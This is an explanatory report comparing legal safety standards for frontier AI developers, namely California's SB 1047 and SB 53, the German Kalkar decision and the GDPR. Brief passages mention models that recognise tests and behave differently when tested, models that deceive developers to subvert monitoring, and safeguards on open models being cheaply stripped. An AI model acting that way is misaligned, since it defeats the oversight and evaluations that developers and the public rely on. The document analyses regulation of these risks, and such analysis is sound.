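# Reasonable care, unreasonable risk and state of the art: legal safety standards for frontier AI developers

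## What do "reasonable care", "unreasonable risk" and "state of the art" mean in law?

"Reasonable care", "unreasonable risk" and "state of the art" are legal standards for how safe a person's or company's conduct or products must be, and they don't specify a number. Judges and regulators have applied them for decades to road accidents, factory emissions, nuclear reactors and data security. Since 2024, lawmakers in California and the European Union have used the same phrases in texts aimed at developers of the most capable AI models, which have no agreed numerical test of safety.

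A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. US state laws on frontier models identify them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and set the threshold at 10^26. Legislators worry partly about misuse, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and partly about what a model might do on its own. A model is aligned if it reliably acts as its developers and users intend, including when nobody is monitoring it. There is not yet an accepted way to show that a frontier model is aligned. In the meantime, developers write safety frameworks, which are policies on how they test for severe risks and what they do when they find them. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 called such a document a "safety and security protocol". SB 53, which became law a year later, calls it a "frontier AI framework", a term added in late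 amendments, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis.

### Rules and standards

A rule specifies in advance what counts as compliance. A standard requires a quality, such as care, and leaves a judge or regulator to decide afterwards whether the conduct had it. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, and the duty to drive carefully is a standard. A driver who does 48 km/h in thick fog obeys the speed limit but quite possibly breaches the duty.

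The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, contained both numerical rules and an open-ended standard. The bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General. It would also have required them to take "reasonable care" against certain disasters, a duty that has no numerical threshold.

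These rules contain standards, though. The $100 million was a figure "as reasonably assessed by the developer". The 72 hours began when the developer learned of an incident, or learned enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one had occurred. An event counted as an incident only if it "demonstrably" raised the risk of a critical harm, which the bill defined as mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from specified causes, or something comparably grave. Deciding when the 72 hours began therefore took judgment.

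The usual argument for using standards rather than rules in a fast-moving field is that rules become outdated. SB 1047 required a state agency to issue new compute thresholds by January 2027 and every year after that, and its dollar amounts rose annually with inflation. "Reasonable care" needed no scheduled updates because what it requires changes as knowledge does. In *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'*, Schmitz gives the same explanation for why legislators leave "state of the art" undefined in European IT security law. They want to leave room for improvement, and a provision that required a fixed level of technology would soon be obsolete.

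A rule also needs a good proxy for danger. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, which is only loosely related to what the model can do, so a compute threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Lawmakers also have to know where to set the threshold. They could have required models to score below a certain figure on a test of weapons knowledge, but in 2024 nobody could have defended that figure for long.

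Standards also create uncertainty. A developer can be sure what the law required only after a court or regulator has ruled, and two judges may see the same conduct differently. Where accidents are common, as on the roads, thousands of decided cases gradually make the standard predictable. That process would be slow for frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers and will hopefully have very few catastrophes.

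SB 1047 was meant to reduce the problem by requiring each developer to write its own safety and security protocol. The protocol had to state its requirements "in an objective manner", with enough detail for an auditor or other third party to check whether the developer had followed them. The reasonable care standard still governed whether those requirements were sufficient.

### Conduct and remaining danger

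Reasonable care, a term from negligence law, means the care that a reasonable person would take in the same circumstances. American tort law, which governs compensation for wrongful injury, already requires it of nearly everyone. A person who sues for negligence must establish four elements: duty, breach, causation and harm.

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to disable a hospital's computers, a patient dies, and the family sues the developer. The family must first show that the developer owed them a duty, meaning a legal obligation to take care for people in the patient's position. They must then show breach, meaning that the developer did less than a reasonable developer would have done, perhaps by releasing the model without testing its skill at cyberattacks. To prove causation, they must show that the attack would have failed or not happened if the developer had been careful. They must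 also show that the connection between the developer's carelessness and the death is close enough for the law to hold the developer responsible, even though a criminal made the final choice. Last, they must show actual harm, because a reckless release that hurts nobody gives no one a negligence claim.

A statute can change these elements. SB 1047 would have imposed the duty itself, so no one would have had to argue about whether it existed. The Attorney General could have sought an injunction against a violation, and civil penalties for one that posed "an imminent risk or threat to public safety" even if nobody had yet been hurt. Compensation after the event is a poor remedy for harms on the scale that the bill addressed, and the company responsible might be insolvent and unable to pay it.

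A developer's conduct meets the standard of reasonable care if a reasonable developer would not have done more. "Unreasonable risk" refers to the danger that remains once all the precautions are in place. A risk is unreasonable if it is too large to be justified by the burden of reducing it and the benefits of taking it.

SB 1047 used both "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk". Before release, a developer would have had to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards against critical harm. The bill also barred release "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable such harm. A developer could run every test a careful competitor would run, install every known safeguard, and still find that the model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen more lethal. That developer would have taken reasonable care so far, but the bill would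 still have forbidden the release. A developer that skipped its tests but happened to build a harmless model would have breached the duty of care without releasing anything dangerous.

Two less prominent provisions of the bill rely on the same distinction. The bill required a senior officer to sign an annual statement assessing, among other things, the risk that compliance with the protocol "may be insufficient" to prevent critical harm. It also protected employees who reported a model that posed an unreasonable risk "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law".

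Reasonable care and unreasonable risk overlap. Tort lawyers have long described negligence as conduct that exposes others to an unreasonable risk, and SB 1047 joined the phrases in a single duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A developer that knowingly releases a model that is too dangerous has not taken reasonable care. But if thorough testing misses a dangerous capability, the developer may have taken reasonable care and still have released a model that it should have kept back. The bill's ban on release did not mention the developer's knowledge. However, any judgment of risk depends on the information used to make it, so a court would have had to choose between what the developer knew at the time, what it could have found out, and what became known later.

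### State of the art: the three levels of the Kalkar decision

European technology law more often starts from the available technology than from the reasonable person. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) is the classic account of how demanding a standard based on technology can be. In December 1972 the authorities granted a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces plutonium as it runs, at Kalkar in western Germany. A farmer who lived within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology", and the Constitutional Court had to decide whether parliament should have set a more concrete standard.

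The Court held that the Act was precise enough. In its reasoning, it distinguished three levels at which a law can tie safety to technical knowledge. English translations use different names for these levels, and this report uses the names in Schmitz.

**Generally accepted rules of technology** are those that most practitioners in a field accept and have tried out in practice. An operator held to this level may use the same method as its competitors, even if a better one is on sale. Schmitz notes that published technical standards, such as Germany's DIN norms, are presumed to reflect the accepted rules, though a party can rebut this presumption. Courts find this level easy to apply because they need only establish the majority opinion among technicians. But it lags behind developing technology, as the Constitutional Court remarked.

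**State of the art** drops the requirement of general acceptance. The operator has to look beyond common practice to the most effective measure it can actually obtain. Courts find this standard harder to apply because there may be no majority opinion to find, and Schmitz observes that judges then have to engage with disputes among technicians.

**State of science and technology** is the level the Atomic Energy Act requires. The operator must take the precautions that the latest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary, even if no one sells the equipment or can build it. If a necessary precaution is beyond present engineering, the reactor gets no licence.

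Filters for a factory chimney illustrate how the three standards differ. Suppose most plants fit a filter described in a published norm, while two suppliers offer a newer one that catches far more dust. A university laboratory has shown that a third design would catch nearly all the dust, but nobody manufactures it. Under accepted rules, the factory may use the common filter. Under state of the art, it would be expected to use the newer one. Under state of science and technology, it would have to meet the level of protection shown in the laboratory, and it could not operate if it were unsafe without the third filter, even though that filter is not yet made.

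Measures move through these levels over time. In a guideline for the German IT security association TeleTrusT, Bartels, Barth and colleagues (2023) describe how a security measure starts in research, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, and becomes an accepted rule as it spreads and standards bodies describe it. Eventually experts lose confidence in it, and nobody should then use it, though it may still be on sale. To decide which level a measure has reached, they ask experts a fixed set of questions about how far specialists recognise it and how well practice has proven it, and average the scores. In their view, a company that checked its defences once and has only installed updates since cannot show that it meets the state of the art, because it has to keep comparing those defences with the alternatives on the market.

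The boundaries between the three levels are not sharp. Bartels and colleagues say a measure becomes state of the art when it enters the market, but their criteria for judging products include successful testing in practice. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, also refers to measures that have been successfully tested in practice. A newly launched product might therefore meet the market-entry test without meeting the practical one. Lawyers also disagree about whether economics is part of the definition. Schmitz and the TeleTrusT guideline treat the state of the art as purely objective, so an operator's budget does not affect what counts as state of the art and is considered, if at all, under other words in the statute. BAFU's *Rechtsgutachten Stand der Technik*, a legal opinion for the Swiss environment office, includes economics in the definition by requiring that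 firms can use the technique in practice on economically acceptable terms.

The BSI says that no one can describe the state of the art in general, conclusive terms, because the necessary measures depend on the case. German law lets operators of critical infrastructure, or their trade associations, write sector standards and submit them to the BSI for approval. The water sector got the first such approval in August 2017. Bartels and colleagues complain that it is still unclear what criteria the sector used to choose its measures or the BSI used to accept them. Schmitz worries that trade associations have an interest in winning approval for what they already regard as best practice, which may fall short of the state of the art.

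The Constitutional Court recognised that open wording shifts work from parliament to officials and judges, who must make up for what it called the "regulatory deficit". It accepted this for the sake of safety. Rigid rules, if anyone could write them, would fix protection at the level of the day they were passed, which the Court called "regression at the expense of safety". Parliament had to make the basic decision to allow nuclear power, which it had done in the Act, and might have to reconsider if later developments called that decision into question. Beyond that, the Court considered the executive better equipped than parliament to assess risks and keep adjusting the safety measures.

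That reasoning is persuasive for reactors, but it depends on an authority that examines each installation before it operates. SB 1047 had no licensing step. The developer would have assessed its own model, with a yearly outside audit, and the Attorney General could have sued. Open wording does less for safety when no expert body is responsible for deciding beforehand what it requires.

Even the strictest of the three levels does not require certainty. The Court read the Atomic Energy Act as allowing a licence even though no one could rule out future damage with absolute certainty. The probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the graver the possible harm, the lower it had to be. German lawyers call the risk that remains the residual risk. Under the American idea of unreasonable risk, the tolerable probability also falls as the possible harm grows. But in the Court's account,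 the benefits of running a reactor are not weighed for each plant, because Parliament had already weighed them when it chose to permit nuclear power.

### How the GDPR weighs the state of the art against cost and risk

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, uses "state of the art" less strictly. Article 32, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 32 GDPR Security of processing*, requires organisations that handle personal data to take technical and organisational measures that give "a level of security appropriate to the risk". In choosing those measures, they must take into account the state of the art, the costs of implementation, the nature and purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. The binding requirement is the appropriate level of security, and the state of the art is one of several factors in deciding what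 is appropriate.

In practice, an organisation first assesses the risk, then looks at the most effective protections on the market and what they cost, and picks a set that fits the risk. A clinic that stores psychiatric records will need strong encryption and strict access controls, because a leak would have grave consequences. A chess club with a mailing list needs much less protection, even though it can buy the same products.

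Cost has a limited role. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explained it in *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020), which concern a neighbouring article with the same list of considerations. An organisation need not spend disproportionately when a cheaper measure is also effective, but it may not use cost as a reason to leave people unprotected. The Board also says that the "state of the art" changes over time, so a measure that was once good enough may no longer be, and it applies the term to staff training and internal policies as well as technology. It cites the Kalkar decision as a possible basis for an objective definition of the term.

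"State of the art" can also protect a defendant. In 2019 hackers stole data from Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, and the claims that followed went to the EU's Court of Justice. Porcedda (2024) analyses the case in *The GDPR as a cyber risk management system*. According to SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties*, the Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, wrote that a breach does not by itself prove that the security measures were inappropriate. He added that the state of the art limits what the law can demand to what was reasonably possible at the time. The Court agreed in December 2023 that a breach alone is not enough. European product liability law has gone further and made the state of the art a defence. Under the 1985 directive, which Schmitz cites, a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that the science of the day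 could not have revealed the defect.

How strict a "state of the art" requirement is therefore depends on the wording around it. An operator has little discretion if it must comply with the state of the art, but considerable discretion if it must only take it into account. The EU AI Act requires providers to evaluate the most advanced general-purpose models with state-of-the-art tools and protocols. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can use to show they comply with the Act, defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice.

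| Instrument | Status | Main qualitative term | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Reasonable care; unreasonable risk | California Attorney General, had it become law |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Catastrophic risk ("foreseeable and material"); no general duty of care | California Attorney General |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force; duties apply since August 2025 | State of the art | European Commission, through its AI Office |
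| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary; published July 2025 | State of the art | None of its own; the AI Office monitors signatories when it enforces the Act |
| GDPR, Article 32 | In force; applies since May 2018 | Security appropriate to the risk, taking the state of the art into account | National data protection authorities; courts in claims for compensation |

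## What did California's SB 1047 ask of developers, and why was it contested?

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, carried SB 1047 through the legislature. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The legislature passed the final text on 28 and 29 August 2024, after months of amendments, and the governor vetoed it on 29 September.

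The bill's main requirements for developers are in section 22603. Several of its provisions require developers to take reasonable care, while subdivision (c) bans unreasonable risk without mentioning care.

### The duties of care

Before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections suited to the risks, a way to shut down every copy of the model under its control, and a written safety and security protocol. Under paragraph (a)(3), the protocol had to specify protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to set out a procedure for testing, with reasonable care, whether the model or a modified copy of it posed such a risk. Paragraph (a)(8), a catch-all, required reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against the same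 risks.

Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer also had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm. The developer had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Paragraph (b)(3) then required the developer to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards.

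Suppose a developer expects its next model to be good at virology. Before training, it writes a plan for testing whether the model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The plan has to cover fine-tuned copies, which someone has trained further on new data, perhaps to stop them refusing requests. After training, the developer runs the tests, finds that the model can give some of this help, and adds filters that block requests for it. The bill did not specify how many testers to hire or how often a filter may fail. The developer would have decided both, and a court might later have asked whether a reasonable developer would have done more.

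Paragraph (a)(3) refers to "the developer's duty" to avoid producing a dangerous model as if another provision had created that duty, but none does so in those words. Paragraph (a)(8) comes closest. The duty also resembles the one that negligence law already imposes, and the bill's supporters relied heavily on that resemblance.

All of this concerned only critical harm. The term covered the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties. It also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for, and harmful conduct by a model under limited human oversight that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. The cyberattacks and model conduct had to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Other harms counted if they were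 comparably severe.

Harm did not count under the bill if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, gave the example of a model that helps someone release a bioweapon by synthesising obscure virology papers. That harm would count because, although the papers are public, only a specialist could put them together.

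An earlier draft had a wider exception, for harms that would not have been significantly harder to cause without the model. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, pointed out that this might excuse the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the maker could just as easily have used a knife.

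### Could a careful developer breach the ban on release?

The ban in subdivision (c) covered use inside the company as well as release. A developer that kept a dangerous model from the public but had it write software for its own engineers would have violated the ban.

The drafting history suggests that the ban was meant to apply however careful the developer had been. Until June 2024, the bill required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection looked up the word in Merriam-Webster and concluded that a developer could arguably comply by trying its best not to release the model. The committee replaced the wording with a flat prohibition, a change that would have been unnecessary if legislators had wanted another duty of care.

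However, applying the phrase "unreasonable risk" still requires some of the same judgment. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defined it as a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. If that person is assumed to know only what the developer could have known, a developer that tested well and found nothing would seldom breach the ban.

An earlier draft of SB 1047 partly defined what a developer should have known. Under that draft, a risk was reasonably foreseeable if, by the time of release, another developer of a comparable model or a body such as the US AI Safety Institute had identified it. This test applied only to an exemption from the bill's duties. The June amendments removed both, and the final text has no replacement.

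As the ban was worded, a careful developer could still have breached it, either because its tests missed a danger or because the danger emerged later. Suppose that six months after launch an outside researcher finds a cheap way to strip out a model's safeguards. Even if the developer was careful at launch, it is now offering a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and it would have to repair or withdraw it. A company that runs the model on its own computers can do that, but one that has published the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run a copy, cannot take them back. The text doesn't make clear whether a past publication counts as continuing to make a model available.

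The bill's penalty clause applies to any violation of the chapter that causes harm or imminent danger, including a breach of the ban. Supporters sometimes described the bill more narrowly, as if only care mattered. The blogger thezvi, for example, wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that the Attorney General could fine a developer that violated the statute by failing to take reasonable care.

### The four factors and the duty to consider guidance

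Section 22606(b) listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care, and called them "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol
- how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it
- whether the protocol, in quality and implementation, was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models
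- the quality and rigour of the developer's work in investigating, documenting, evaluating and managing the risks of critical harm

The list applied only to reasonable care, so a court deciding whether a release breached the ban would have had no statutory factors to apply.

The first two factors would have discouraged opposite kinds of evasion. A developer would not have done well on both by writing a weak protocol that was easy to follow, or by writing a demanding one and letting its staff skip the tests.

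The comparison with other developers was probably the most important factor, because it offered a benchmark when no official one existed. The bill required each developer to publish its protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and let the Attorney General request the full version. If one company published a plan to test its models for sabotage before using them internally, a rival with no such test would then have had a weaker protocol by comparison. But there are so few companies to compare that a "comparable" protocol might only mean that three or four commercial rivals had skipped the same precaution. Because the factor was not conclusive, a court could still have found all of them careless, as American courts can already do when a whole industry is lax.

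The factors do not include the cost of a precaution, the probability of harm or the benefits of releasing the model. A court would probably have considered these anyway, since the list is not presented as complete. Much of the list concerns process, which suits judges because they can more easily tell whether a company ran its tests than whether the tests measured the right thing.

Section 22603(i) also required developers to consider industry best practices and applicable guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), California's Government Operations Agency and other reputable standard-setting organisations. A developer could consider guidance and reject it, though it would have been wise to record why. The much stricter March draft had required developers to implement all such guidance, including industry best practices.

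The Government Operations Agency would have issued its own guidance every year from 2027, once a nine-member Board of Frontier Models had approved it. Supporters called this guidance voluntary in their summary, but it could include "more specific components of" the duties in section 22603, so a developer that ignored it would have had to justify that in court. Over time, the guidance could have clarified what reasonable care required without the need for a lawsuit.

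### Penalties and injunctions

The Attorney General could seek a civil penalty from a developer only for a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The harm did not have to be a critical harm. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for any later violation. For a model that took $200 million of compute, the caps would be $20 million and $60 million. Both are small beside the $500 million of damage in the bill's definition of critical harm, although the Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages. A developer could not use a contract to shift its liability to customers.

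The final text of SB 1047 required harm or imminent danger for civil penalties, but not for injunctions. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) incorrectly states that the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened. However, as Calvin noted, California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. An Attorney General who learned that a company was about to release an untested and possibly dangerous model might have met that standard, but one who had found only a sloppy protocol probably would not have.

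In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March draft, staff explained that injunctions and damages required harm or an imminent threat, while civil penalties did not. The August amendments reversed this, which protected developers from fines for carelessness that had hurt nobody but, at least on paper, made it easier to get a court order against them. The amendments also removed the explicit references to shutting down or deleting a model as remedies.

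### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

The central test in the bill changed twice in five months.

The March draft relied on a "positive safety determination". Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out the possibility that the model had, or might come close to having, a "hazardous capability". This meant a capability that could be used to enable the kind of disaster later called a critical harm. Developers that could rule this out were exempt from most of the bill's duties. A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the requirement a catch-22, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Senate Judiciary Committee staff replied that the bill only required developers to determine whether they could make the finding. The staff expected that most could not, and those developers could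 still train the model under safeguards.

By June, the determination had become a "limited duty exemption", which a developer could claim if it had "reasonable assurance" that the model lacked hazardous capabilities. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also thought it confusing to assess a model before training it, and removed the exemption. Wiener accepted the change at the hearing, according to a CalMatters transcript. The reasonable assurance standard stayed in the bill and now applied to every covered model. The protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk, and identify tests sufficient to give that assurance. The bill's only definition of the term was that it did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty".

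Amendments announced on 15 August replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill and added the factors for judging reasonable care. Calvin said the standard changed because models can behave in unexpected ways and developers could not foresee every potential harm. He also described reasonable care as the most common standard in existing tort liability.

| Version | Main test | Release of a model with unreasonable risk | Best practices and guidance | Civil penalties |
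|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Can the developer reasonably exclude a hazardous capability? If not, safeguards apply | Developer must "refrain" | Implement | No harm required |
| June 2024, as the Assembly committee amended it | Protocol and tests give reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Consider official guidance | No harm required |
| August 2024, final | Developer takes reasonable care | Prohibited | Consider best practices and official guidance | Harm or imminent risk required |

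Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, influenced the August amendments. It had sent the legislature a "Support if Amended" letter, and thezvi wrote that many of the changes followed its suggestions. Brookings attributed the limit on enforcement before harm to a request from Anthropic. It thought the "reasonable assurance" standard was probably removed partly because opponents had wrongly claimed that developers would have to prove their models safe.

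Legally, reasonable assurance depends on how good the evidence is, while reasonable care depends on what the developer did. Suppose a model refuses to help with weapons in every test, but researchers suspect it can recognise tests and behaves differently in them. Under the June text, a court could well have found that such tests gave no reasonable assurance, and the developer would have had to wait for better ones. Under the August text, a developer that had run the best available tests and added every safeguard a careful competitor would add could claim to have met its duty of care. The public would then have borne more of the risk from dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for.

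The August text kept the ban on release. But the Attorney General, as the party bringing the case, would have had to show that the risk was unreasonable, with only the same inconclusive tests as evidence.

Supporters of the bill accepted that the new standard was weaker. thezvi called it more relaxed, and Brookings expected less rigorous safety but more legal certainty, since reasonable care has hundreds of years of precedent. The gain in certainty was probably modest, because courts had never applied reasonable care to the training of a frontier model. How much rigour the bill lost is also unclear, because a lenient court might have read "reasonable assurance" as requiring little more than care.

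### The objections and the sponsors' reply

The technology industry was divided over the bill. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) listed Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, also opposed it, according to TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence 'Safety' Bill*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award for their work on AI, supported it.

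The Chamber of Commerce coalition argued that developers had no settled practice to measure themselves against. It said nobody knew what would count as "industry best practices" for such models or which standard-setting bodies mattered, and that California should let the US AI Safety Institute finish its work first. Senate Judiciary Committee staff partly agreed, saying that reasonableness was common in tort law but appeared in so many of the bill's definitions and standards that readers might struggle to interpret them. Wiener answered that the bill's wording was deliberately open because it was not yet possible to specify all the appropriate guidelines. Some shared practice did exist, since seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their systems before release.

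The sponsors' side also replied, more generally, that negligence law already applied. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill", with no exception for AI companies. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* concluded that the bill gave developers more clarity than they already had. That is a good answer to the charge that SB 1047 created the uncertainty, because without the bill a developer faces an equally vague standard and has no list of factors to guide it.

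Pointing to Section 1714 is a weaker answer to the charge that the bill increased the burden, because that section applies only after an injury, whereas the Attorney General could have enforced SB 1047 beforehand. A vague duty is more worrying when someone is checking compliance before any injury occurs. Later amendments reduced this worry by tying fines to harm or imminent danger and by no longer requiring developers to implement every piece of guidance.

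Other critics said that the bill demanded proof of safety. Brookings quoted Caltech researchers who considered the required confidence "virtually impossible". It also quoted the Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, who said that coders would have to "predict every possible use of their model". Earlier drafts made developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and the startup investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that they could therefore go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener replied that good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions are not perjury, and the August amendments removed the perjury clause.

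The appeal to negligence law works well for the duties of care. A driver doesn't have to prove that no child will ever run into the road, only to drive so that she could probably stop if one did. The appeal does less to answer worries about the ban on release. A developer had to judge whether the remaining risk was unreasonable, and Brookings conceded that it is difficult to draw out everything a frontier model can do, so a company with poor tests might not have known whether it was obeying the law.

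The objection about other people's misuse was the hardest to answer. The Chamber of Commerce wanted liability to rest with the user who intended the harm. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that developers would have to guard against the actions of third parties who used the model. Li feared that the shutdown requirement would kill open models, whose developers cannot control copies once they are public. The final text limited the requirement to models under the developer's control, which addressed Li's point.

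On misuse more generally, the sponsors again pointed to existing law, under which a careless person can owe damages for foreseeable harm. The bill also required the model to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm. Calvin said that a developer would not be liable if the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, and used enough compute, became the developer responsible for the resulting model.

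Supporters understood the original developer to remain responsible for modified copies below that threshold. The definition is awkward and can be read as covering only copies whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would make little sense. But dangerous modifications can cost very little. In June, when the threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations with no dollar figure attached, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide margin. They cited leaked figures that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text a model processes, though they warned that the figures might be unreliable. OpenAI said that fine-tuning began to change its models' behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which staff estimated at about 200,000 tokens, or about one 65-millionth as much data.

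Brookings added that committed individuals could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. It accepted that a jury might therefore find the unrestricted release of a dangerous model careless, but argued that a jury might do so under ordinary tort law too. That may well be right, but it would have done little to reassure anyone planning to release an open model, because it means they were already exposed to liability.

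For thezvi, the main thing SB 1047 would have added to existing negligence law was transparency. Developers would have had to publish their protocols and undergo yearly audits, and the Attorney General would have had clear standing to sue. After a disaster, a court would have had the company's own plan and risk assessment to examine. Most of this could have worked without a new duty of care, and SB 53 later required developers to publish safety frameworks without imposing one.

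### What the veto was about

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied "stringent standards" to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted regulation to be based on empirical evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

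The care standard was not among these grounds, and the message does not mention reasonable care, unreasonable risk or negligence. The closest remark, about stringent standards, concerns the range of uses that the bill covered. A governor doesn't have to list every reason for a veto, and ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* reported that Newsom had told a conference earlier that month that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry". But the message does not reject a duty of care as such. In it, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that safety protocols must be adopted and that the consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable".

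His point about smaller models was fair. Assembly staff had acknowledged in June that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of critical harm, while models trained with 10^26 might prove harmless. The bill let the Government Operations Agency adjust the compute threshold, but only new legislation could have lowered the $100 million cost threshold, so a dangerous model that cost less than that to train could have stayed outside the law.

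The complaint about context is only partly right. Reasonable care depends on the circumstances, and the safeguards only had to be "appropriate", so a model that just sorted a company's mail would have needed fewer of them than one that controlled laboratory equipment. However, the protocol, tests and annual audit applied to every covered model in use, whatever its purpose.

When he announced the veto, Newsom said he was working with leading researchers and industry figures, according to Axios. One of them was Fei-Fei Li.

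## What did SB 53 and later state laws put in place of a duty of care?

SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they handle severe risks and to do what they say they will. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 followed the recommendations of a working group that Newsom convened after the veto. A California Legislature analysis called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

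### What SB 53 requires

As enacted, California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines two groups of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

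A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it treats a model's capabilities as potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification.

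Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller company's report contains simple facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

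A developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Few events qualify as critical safety incidents. Unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

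The act protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger to certain colleagues or to the authorities. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, but the company need not have broken any law.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, from a large developer that fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or fails to comply with its own framework. Frontier developers with too little revenue to count as large must also publish transparency reports, but the penalty clause doesn't apply to them.

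None of these provisions requires reasonable care or bans the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Suppose a large developer's tests show that a new model gives expert-level help with making a nerve agent. SB 1047 would have barred release if the risk remaining after safeguards was unreasonable. Under SB 53, the developer must summarise the result, avoid misleading anyone about it and take whatever steps its framework prescribes. If the framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive, she can approve the release without putting the company in breach.

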